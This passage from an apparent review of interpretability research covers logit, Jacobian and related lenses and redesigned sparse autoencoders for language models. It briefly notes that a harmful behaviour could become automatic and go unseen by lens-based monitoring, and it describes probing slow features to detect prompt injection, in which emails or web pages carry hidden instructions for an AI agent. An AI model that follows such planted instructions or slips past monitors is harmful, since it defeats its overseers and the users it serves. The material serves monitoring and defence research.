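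An earlier correction, the tuned lens, did worse on the Mars prompt, giving "red" from layer 38 onward. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) called the logit lens "often brittle" and trained an adjustment for each layer to match the model's final prediction. This training tends to make the tuned lens skip the steps that lead to the answer.

The J-lens recovered the hidden step most reliably on each of six types of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for arithmetic, misspelled words and prompts in other languages. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an extreme example from another model, on a text that describes a boot striking a sphere but avoids the word "ball". At one middle layer, the J-lens assigns the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens assigns punctuation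 fragments about 0.001 each.

When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to SAE features, some got much better token lists than others. A feature labelled "numeric constraints and ranges" has "limits", "Limit" and "lím" among its top tokens, which express one concept in several forms and languages. It fires on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model is not about to output the word "limit". But features with scores this concentrated, excluding those that just trigger the next word, made up at most about 15% of the dictionary at any layer. The features with the least concentrated scores were mostly for syntax and bookkeeping, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and their top tokens had nothing to do with the texts that activate them. For many features, then, a better projection will not make the promoted-tokens panel informative.

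### Does the model use what the lens shows?

A lens could find concepts that are present in an activation but play no part in the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another and let the model continue. Each token has its own J-lens direction, a row of $\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{J}_\ell$. If an activation contains the direction for "spider", $\mathbf{v}_s$, with strength $c_s$ and the direction for "ant", $\mathbf{v}_a$, with strength $c_a$, the exchange is

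$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (c_s - c_a)(\mathbf{v}_a - \mathbf{v}_s)$$

which leaves the rest of the activation alone. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the exchange it answers 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "ant" partly encodes "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer instead of changing a step in the reasoning.

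The researchers also tested whether one direction can serve many purposes. They replaced the J-lens direction for France with the one for China in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar swaps for months, animals and number words. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its directions for them may not match the J-lens directions.

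These directions account for little of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of an activation that can be rebuilt by adding a few J-lens directions, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. They used a separate method to find the model's full representation of a concept, and the J-space part held only 6% to 7% of its variance. When they asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, swapping the J-space part for another sport's put the new sport among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the representation.

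### Reportable and automatic processing

From this, Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models keep a small set of representations they can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that people have conscious access to the few contents their brain makes available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

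Their clearest evidence comes from tasks that use the same fact in different ways. Given a passage in Spanish, the model can name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When the researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space, the model named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout during all three tasks, including the continuation, so a concept can appear there without driving what the model is doing.

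A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When the model continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it breaks its own lines at about the right place, yet no character counts appear in the lens. Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties doesn't move the line break. If the prompt asks for the length of a line, counts do appear, and the same change turns an answer of 46 into 65. The model has the count in both cases, but the count appears in the lens only when the task calls for a report or a further step of reasoning.

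Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions to almost nothing. It barely affected sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions or finding an answer in a given passage. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

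The link to reporting follows partly from how the lens works, because it picks out directions by their effect on output tokens, so changing those directions should change what the model outputs. The findings that the same directions carry intermediate steps, and that some tasks can do without them, support the claim more strongly because the lens's construction does not guarantee them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which replicated the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, accepts that the lens finds something significant but warns against reading too much into the workspace comparison after the fact.

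*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the correct token at all 11 layers tested. Using 150 texts instead of 30 hardly helped. In Anthropic's own tests, the J-lens also came last at predicting the next token, because it is meant to show intermediate steps instead. But the post reports a second loss, on a task it argues the J-lens should win, so the method may work less well in small, old models. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and do not know how their findings depend on size.

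### What the lens still leaves out

In roughly the first third of a model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers contain nothing the lens could identify or whether the lens misses what is there. A 2026 forum post, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, tests the second possibility. The J-lens calculation runs backward through every later layer, so errors can build up before it reaches the early ones. The R-lens changes only this backward calculation. It treats rescaling factors as constants, replaces curved responses with straight lines, and splits the credit evenly where two signals multiply.

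The layer at which a concept first appears shows the difference:

| Token being read | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | basketball | layer 4 | layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | layer 4 | never |

These are selected examples, but the R-lens also recovered more hidden steps on average in every model except the smallest of each type. The gain was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). On 30 two-step questions, removing R-lens directions lowered accuracy more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions in nearly all the models. At least some of the failures to detect concepts in early layers therefore came from the lens. The J-lens does detect most of these concepts in later layers, so the improvement matters more for following a computation than for detecting whether a concept is present.

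Other refinements change the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also adopts the R-lens changes and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor, but they call the result preliminary and give no figures in the update. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes another version, by Yan and colleagues, that keeps only the pairs of positions with the strongest effects. This version gave fewer irrelevant tokens and showed some concepts earlier.

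None of these changes helps with a concept that has no single-token name. The J-lens shows "photosynthesis" only as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader has to combine. Gurnee and colleagues tried a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would appear, and the researchers derived a direction from the model's average activation at the end of those passages. As the names of hidden concepts grew from one token to four, the J-lens found far fewer of the concepts, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

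The oracle lens doesn't need a fixed vocabulary. It uses a second model, trained to propose short phrases whose directions together rebuild part of the activation. For a piece of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance after a rescaling that evens out the activation's directions. Natural language autoencoders also turn activations into text, but they are designed to rebuild the whole activation.

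A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. A readout containing "Alice", "Bob" and "owes" does not show who owes whom. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and a reader can't easily tell which of them are noise. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* found Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in readouts for ambiguous text such as poems, jokes and crossword hints. These tokens play a causal part in the model's ability to work out the context, even though they look like clutter.

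The J-lens's largest omission is automatic processing. J-lens directions never explained more than 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions would explain, and the character count the model uses to decide when to break a line did not appear in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough. They therefore recommend using the lens alongside SAEs and other methods, and do not consider it sufficient for monitoring on its own.

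## Are abstract concepts crowded out by words and formatting?

Ordinary dictionaries do contain abstract features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although they had trained the SAEs only on text. Some features cover both concrete and abstract forms of an idea, such as code with a security flaw and a general discussion of such flaws. A feature for transit infrastructure fires on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, which have little vocabulary in common. Other features relate to lying, flattery and power-seeking, though the researchers caution that representing lies is different from telling them.

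The researchers trained these SAEs on the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. For four features, including the transit one, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations each by how well the text fitted the proposed meaning, and the strongest activations all fitted it well. Interventions also changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched the features' apparent meanings. For example, when the researchers forced the code error feature to a large negative value, the model treated faulty code as if it worked.

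These examples show that an SAE that rebuilds activations one token at a time can learn abstract concepts, but they don't show how many it misses. Templeton and colleagues chose the four features for their straightforward meanings so that the ratings would be reliable, and they say that more abstract features are harder to score. They also had trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its description.

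### Why wording takes up so much of a dictionary

A language model uses its activation at each token to predict the next one, so the activation carries information about the current word, the grammar and the layout as well as the subject of the text. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct all of this with a limited number of active features, and its training loss penalizes an error about punctuation as much as an equally large error about meaning. Its features can therefore represent details of wording. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for the word "The" at the start of sentences. Anthropic researchers complained in *Circuits Updates* that many SAE features are "boring" because they concern syntax or the particular tokens a model uses to express a decision. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations,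 and an investigator has to find the interesting ones.

The sparsity penalty can tilt the balance further towards wording. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show this with a simple model of an activation during reasoning:

$$\mathbf{x} = a\,\mathbf{v} + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction of a cue that appears in most reasoning, such as the word "wait". The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread at random over many other directions. Even if the dictionary is perfect and has an entry for every one of these directions, the penalty reduces each feature's strength by $\lambda/2$ and switches off any feature that would otherwise be weaker than that.

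With $a = b = 1$, a hundred other directions and $\lambda = 0.4$, the two parts of the activation are equally large on average, but the varying part has a typical size of only 0.1 in any one direction. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length. Only about five of the hundred other directions exceed the threshold of 0.2, and together they keep about 1% of the varying part's squared length. A feature for "wait" therefore keeps most of its strength, while nearly all of the content ends up in the reconstruction error.

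The result depends on the assumption that only the cue is common to all reasoning. If a language model had a single direction for abandoning a plan, an SAE could represent it as efficiently as the word "wait". Ma and colleagues use the calculation to motivate their experiments, which test features from real models.

### Inserting trigger words into ordinary text

Researchers often look for reasoning features by running a model on reasoning and on ordinary text, then keeping the features that are much more active on the reasoning. But written reasoning has its own vocabulary, so this method could just as easily select features that respond to words like "wait" or "let's".

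Ma and colleagues tested this on 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. One dataset consisted of difficult maths problems with worked solutions, and the other of questions on many subjects with written-out reasoning. The ordinary text was general web text. The researchers took each feature's highest activation in each 64-token excerpt and measured the contrast with Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of effect size:

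$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning text} - \text{mean on ordinary text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

They kept the 100 features with the highest $d$ in each combination. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning text and inserted three of them into ordinary text. They also tried inserting short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually come before them. Then they calculated $d$ again, this time between the altered and the original ordinary text. The table gives the range of results for the three main models across layers and datasets:

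| Model | Strong response ($d \ge 0.8$) | Any response ($d \ge 0.2$) | No clear response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% | 17–55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% | 10–28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% | 23–41% |

Ma and colleagues emphasise the range of 45% to 90%, which includes weak responses. The figures for strong responses are a safer estimate of how many features mainly detect words. Even these may be somewhat high, because the researchers classified each feature by the type of insertion that had the largest effect. Also, a high $d$ means that the activation rose a lot relative to its usual variation, but it could still be below the level it reaches in real reasoning.

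The features with no clear response might have been detecting reasoning itself, so Ma and colleagues tried to find counterexamples for them. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, a feature's strongest tokens and passages, and asked it to guess what pattern the feature responds to. Gemini then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the original passages, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the original passages did at their highest. A paraphrase counted as one if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

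None of the 248 features in this test qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of "We are given" or "The problem asks". The dashboard for such a feature could still look convincing, with reasoning in every top passage and "reasoning" as the label.

The standard was strict, since a feature could track reasoning imperfectly and still fail after ten rounds of deliberate attempts to fool it. The study also covers only single features selected by contrast. Ma and colleagues do not rule out that some features respond to both the wording and the reasoning, or that a model spreads its reasoning over many features.

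They also steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its three highest-ranked features to see whether it would reason better. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. This adds little to the case, because strong steering in almost any direction can make a model's answers worse, and steering with a feature for "wait" might even improve them by making the model write for longer.

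### Features that last from one token to the next

If reconstructing each token separately crowds out abstract concepts, one remedy is to use the fact that subject matter changes more slowly than wording. In a paragraph about photosynthesis, plant biology is relevant to every sentence, while whether a noun is plural is a fact about that one word.

Bhalla and colleagues built this into the training of their temporal SAE, where "temporal" refers to the order of the tokens. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level information. These have to rebuild the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the full set of features then has to rebuild it more accurately. A third term in the loss applies only to the high-level features. If $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the list of their strengths at token $t$, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between two such lists, the main part of this term is

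$$-\log\frac{e^{\,s(\mathbf{z}_t,\ \mathbf{z}_{t-1})}}{\sum_j e^{\,s(\mathbf{z}_t,\ \mathbf{z}^{(j)}_{t-1})}}$$

The sum runs over the preceding token of the same text and tokens from other texts in the training batch. The term is small when the features are similar at neighbouring tokens of one text and different between texts. Without the comparison with other texts, the SAE could make the term small by using features that never change.

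On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 76% for a standard SAE, and its labels scored equally well. Probes trained on its features were better than those trained on the standard SAE's features at identifying an exam question's subject and which question a token came from, and almost as good at identifying parts of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts together, the most active features changed near the joins, although some stayed active into the next text.

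Variations on the training suggest a trade-off between capturing meaning and capturing grammar. In tests on the small model Pythia 160M, the researchers compared each token with a random one up to 25 tokens earlier, instead of with its immediate neighbour. Probe accuracy rose by 11 percentage points for identifying the question and fell by 10 for parts of speech. Giving half of the features to the high-level group had a similar effect.

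Bhalla and colleagues also applied the temporal SAE to a dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two chatbot responses. The features most associated with rejected responses included violence and crime, but also "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases". The last two were unexpected and led the researchers to a flaw in the data. Rejected responses were longer than chosen ones, averaging 49 tokens to 38, partly because people often preferred a short, irrelevant answer to a long, harmful one. A similar SAE without the neighbour term produced features such as "specific bicycle components".

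The temporal SAE requires a fixed number of high-level features. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) instead use training to set how long each feature lasts. They first found that after a feature in a standard SAE fires, the model's later activations continue to point partly in that feature's direction. This effect fades more slowly in real documents than in text assembled from sentences of different documents, so it depends on the continuity of the whole document. The standard SAE doesn't represent this information as continuing, even though the model carries it forward.

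In a persistent SAE, each feature has a state $h_t$ that combines its previous state with its new activation $a_t$:

$$h_t = p\,h_{t-1} + (1-p)\,a_t$$

The SAE uses these states to rebuild the activation, and training sets a separate persistence $p$ for each feature. Without new activation, a feature's state halves after one token if $p = 0.5$, after 69 tokens if $p = 0.99$, and after 693 if $p = 0.999$, the maximum allowed. If a feature's past helps rebuild later activations, training raises its $p$.

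Most features were fast, and a small group were slow. The slow features contained much of the information about subject matter. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject. Probes that used the slowest features did nearly as well as probes that used features selected using the subject labels. The slow features also fired more often than the fast ones on punctuation and conjunctions. Models may gather information about a sentence at such tokens, but a dashboard that highlights a comma would give little hint of this.

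Automatic labels for the slowest 1% of features in Gemma 2 2B scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the fastest half. The scores measure how well a label predicts activations at single tokens, so they favour features with local triggers. Filtering out features with low-scoring labels could therefore remove some of the features that carry the most information about the broader context.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether slow features help to detect prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions for an AI agent. Gemma 2 2B read records of another model working as an agent, and all the attacks in these records had failed. The researchers trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the best detection at the start, but their performance later fell towards chance, while the slow features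 retained a clearer signal.

Part of this advantage follows from the design, because the SAE's own state carries old activations forward whether or not the model still uses them. Steering provides some evidence that the model does use this information. When the researchers asked Gemma whether an injection had occurred, pushing its activations along directions from the slow features changed its answer more than pushing them along directions from the other SAEs. But Gemma was only reading about the attack, so the test doesn't show what influences an agent that is itself under attack.

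The temporal SAE did worse in other comparisons than in its inventors' own. Luo and colleagues found that its high-level features did not clearly last longer than its low-level ones. In their version for Pythia, the high-level features changed more abruptly from token to token than the low-level ones.

### Features for whole passages

A simpler way to reduce the influence of individual words is to average the activations before the SAE sees them. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, do this for each turn in a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. If a turn $T$ has $|T|$ tokens, the SAE has to rebuild

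$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\mathbf{x}_t$$

Averaging keeps what all the tokens share and largely cancels details that vary from token to token. If those details were independent, averaging 100 tokens would shrink them to a tenth of their usual size. Averaging also shortens the output, giving an investigator about 128 active features for the whole turn instead of 128 for every token.

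In one example, the assistant gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, when the right answer is 88. A standard SAE, trained on the same layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, found features for digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE also found a feature labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The model's activations contained some sign that the answer was wrong, or at least that it resembled other wrong answers, and the standard feature list didn't show it. Der and colleagues chose this example by hand for its clear contrast.

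In a broader comparison, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 described each of 2,000 turns in 24 respects, such as topic, tone and factual accuracy. Sonnet then compared two lists of features and judged which described the turn more completely. It chose the turn-averaged list 79.7% of the time over a standard list ranked by each feature's highest activation. But when it had to use a list to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged list and 95.0% with the standard one. Averaging removes many of the specific words that help identify a text.

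The turn-averaged SAE loses much of the detail about single tokens. When Der and colleagues used it to rebuild individual activations, the average squared length of the error was 1.8 times that of the activations, which is worse than guessing zero every time. For the standard SAE, the ratio was 0.16. Averaging can also hide a brief event. If a model changes its plan in ten tokens of a 200-token reply, whatever is distinctive about those tokens shrinks to a twentieth of its size in the average.

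The researchers tried to keep both kinds of information in a nested SAE, in which half of the features rebuild the average and the full set rebuilds the individual tokens. Its error on single tokens was 0.17, almost as low as the standard SAE's. But its feature lists won only 31.5% of comparisons with the other lists, while the turn-averaged SAE's lists won 87.9%.

These results rely heavily on a model's judgement, which turned out to be fragile. In one check, Sonnet chose the turn-averaged list 83.1% of the time, but this fell to 49.1%, no better than chance, when the researchers wrote the first words of its answer for it, a common way to control the format. Doing this had the opposite effect on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A separate measure of how close the feature labels were in meaning to the descriptions also favoured the turn-averaged SAE, but only slightly (0.66 against 0.62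 to 0.65 for the standard lists), and it still depended on labels and descriptions written by models.

Averaging leaves one source of crowding in place, because an SAE that rebuilds an average still gains from representing any words or formatting that recur throughout the passage. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, address this by changing what the SAE has to predict. They divide documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and run the model on two neighbouring chunks separately, so that neither chunk's activations contain information from the other. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$ are the chunks' average activations, and $\mathbf{x}'(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A)$ is the SAE's output for the first, two of their designs minimise

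$$\text{Mean-Chunk: } |\boldsymbol{\mu}_A - \mathbf{x}'(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A)|^2 \qquad \text{Cross-Chunk: } |\boldsymbol{\mu}_B - \mathbf{x}'(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A)|^2$$

Cross-Chunk also predicts in the other direction. Two passages from a report on a volcano may share few words, so the subject often predicts the second passage better than the wording of the first does. A third design, Joint-Chunk, combines both aims.

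Wang and colleagues trained all three, along with a standard SAE and a temporal SAE, on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. Each dictionary had 65,536 features and used the same billion tokens of text. They took 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and showed DeepSeek V4 Flash ten passages that strongly activated each one. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a concept or function and no rule about words or formatting could explain the pattern. Of the sampled features, 34.8% were high-level for Mean-Chunk, against 17.2% for the standard SAE.

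The temporal SAE did no better than the standard one by this measure. This may be because four-fifths of its features are outside the high-level group, so most of a random sample would be features that its neighbour term does not apply to. The test may also favour chunk-level features, because DeepSeek judged whole passages without seeing activation strengths, and the meaning of a token-level feature can depend on exactly where in the passage it fires.

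The researchers also examined the problem Ma and colleagues had raised. A passage can describe backtracking without the word "wait" ("The route is blocked; let's return and try another") or use the word without describing backtracking ("Please wait by the entrance"). For each of five types of reasoning, they chose the best feature in each dictionary and set a threshold that let it fire on at most 5% of unrelated documents. A model then rewrote 100 test passages of each type in two ways, once removing the cue words but keeping the reasoning, and once removing the reasoning but keeping cue words.

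On backtracking without cue words, the Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of passages. The features from the standard and temporal SAEs each detected under 5%, which is no better than their permitted false-alarm rate. But the test was harder on these token-level features. The rewrites removed words that had activated them, and the passages without reasoning were written to include those words. Nothing similar was done with the words that activate the chunk-level features. Wang and colleagues defend the design as realistic, because someone searching for backtracking wants to find cases that lack obvious words. The result is good evidence that the token-level features depend on their trigger words, and weaker evidence that the Mean-Chunk feature has no verbal triggers of its own.

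Results across all five types of reasoning were more modest. Wang and colleagues scored each method by averaging the share of passages it detected without cue words and the share it correctly rejected when only the cue words remained. A feature that never fired would score 50%. The temporal SAE scored 25.9% and the standard SAE 46.6%, while three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. On the unaltered passages, the temporal SAE detected the most reasoning.

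Researchers have tested all four redesigns only on open models of up to 9 billion parameters, with dictionaries of at most 65,536 features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which about 12 million fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A standard SAE of that size may have room for many abstract concepts that a small one leaves out, which would reduce the redesigns' advantage. But a larger dictionary doesn't by itself allow more features to be active on each token, and Anthropic's researchers still called many of their features boring two years after *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

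## What never enters the dictionary of features?

A larger dictionary leaves less of each activation unexplained, but the improvement seems to stop well short of zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction error of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which they call dark matter. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 features active per token, they fitted a curve to the share of variance that a dictionary of $W$ features fails to explain:

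$$\text{unexplained share} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

By this formula, a dictionary of 16,384 features leaves about 31% unexplained, and a dictionary of one million leaves about 22%. If the formula still holds at larger sizes, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave 18.6% unexplained. The larger SAEs also did worst on mostly the same tokens as the smaller ones.

### What the error consists of

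Suppose an activation is two numbers, $(a, b)$, and the SAE has a feature only for the first. It outputs $(a, 0)$, so its error is $(0, b)$, which is the activation multiplied by a fixed matrix. A linear function of the activation should therefore roughly predict the error that comes from missing directions.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark fitted such formulas to hundreds of SAEs. The formulas predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, typically about half, and 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. When the researchers added the predicted error to the SAE's output for the Gemma layer described above, the unexplained share fell to about 12.2%, regardless of dictionary size. The floor of 18.6% would then consist of 12.2 points of nonlinear error and 6.4 points of linear error.

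The linear error probably contains the concepts that a larger dictionary would learn, since only the linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow. The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer of them. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its feature labels scored about five points lower. But the model uses both kinds of error, because restoring either one to the activation improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that error's size.

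The encoder is not the main source of the error. Searching for a better combination of features from the same dictionary reduced the total error slightly and hardly changed the nonlinear error. Allowing more features per token does reduce the nonlinear error, but leaves a longer list to read. The floor is extrapolated from dictionaries of up to a million features, and in some other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. The floor also can't be converted into a number of missing concepts, because a fifth of the variance might hold thousands of faint concepts or very few.

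### Concepts that need more than one direction

A dictionary entry is one direction with a strength, and some concepts don't fit that format. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order.

Seven evenly spaced days lie $360/7 \approx 51.4$ degrees apart. If a feature points at Monday, its reading for each day is the cosine of the angle between them:

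| Day | Angle from Monday | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 102.9° | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | 154.3° | −0.90 |

The ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so the feature fires fully on Monday and at 62% strength on Tuesday and Sunday. Its top passages are all about Monday, and a reader who also checks the weaker ones may take it for a slightly imprecise Monday detector. If the SAE learns an offset that removes the Tuesday and Sunday activations, the page looks cleaner but loses its only hint that the days form a circle.

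Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently, and so would one combining dog breeds, since a dog normally has only one breed. To find irreducible features, the researchers grouped SAE features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a combined score for irreducibility. The dictionary therefore contained the circle of weekdays, for example, only as a group of features, and a dashboard that gives each feature its own page doesn't show the circle on any of them.

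The circle also affects the models' answers. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers moved the activation to a different day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about that day. GPT-2 has the circles too but solved only 8 of the problems, so finding a shape in a model doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

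Researchers disagree about whether the space between the days means anything. Engels and colleagues saw "very early on Monday" shift towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B were 44.3 to 59.8 degrees apart, but that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The paper concludes that weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

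A dictionary could represent the seven weekdays quite well with seven features, losing only their arrangement. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays may be a special case because they are already discrete.

Temperature, colour and age vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents such concepts as curved shapes, which they call manifolds. The five types of SAE they trained spread each curve over many partly redundant features, each responding to a stretch of it, even though a few features that are all active along its whole length could capture it. When the concept was the year, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which fire every ten years, and others for the decade. The page for "years ending in 7" would give a reader no reason to suspect that the feature is part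 of a timeline.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble the curves by grouping features according to how often they fire together or exclude each other. This recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate the groups in a test on three concepts. Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping the best tool available but unreliable, because many features respond to more than one thing.

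### Rare concepts and random seeds

Even a concept with a single clear direction may not get an entry if it is rare. Suppose one concept occurs once in a million tokens and adds 1 to the squared error when the SAE misses it. Another occurs once in a thousand tokens and adds only 0.1. An entry for the second lowers the average error by 0.0001, a hundred times as much as an entry for the first. Templeton and colleagues found this pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the frequency of a chemical element, city, animal or food largely predicted whether the SAE had a feature for it.

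The training text determines these frequencies, so researchers now often train dictionaries for chatbots on conversations as well as web pages. The dictionary also depends on chance, because training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and two seeds can produce quite different dictionaries from the same data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of the features recur with a different seed, and that rare or context-specific ones vary most.

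Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. They counted a feature as recurring in another dictionary if that dictionary had a feature whose direction was within about 46 degrees of it. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels mostly described fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features.

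The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although each SAE divided it differently. This suggests that the information usually survives and only its division into dashboard pages changes. The finding is only limited reassurance for safety work, because a concept that appears once in a million tokens has almost no effect on average performance, however serious it is when it appears.

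### A signal that swamps the rest

A feature that is important to the model may not recur. Many models produce massive activations, which are very large values in a few dimensions of the activation at a few tokens, often the first. They help direct the model's attention mechanism and depend little on what the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values can make a single direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a model's middle layers.

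An SAE can rebuild such a signal in many ways. To produce $(10, 0)$, it can use one feature pointing along $(1, 0)$ with strength 10, or two features at 45 degrees on either side with strength 7.07 each:

$$7.07\,(0.71,\ 0.71) + 7.07\,(0.71,\ -0.71) \approx (10,\ 0)$$

Many recent SAEs limit only the number of active features, and both solutions can fit within the limit, so the random seed determines which one the SAE learns. With the second solution, ablating one feature leaves about $(5, 5)$ or $(5, -5)$. The unwanted second number no longer cancels out, which makes the model's predictions worse and the feature look very important.

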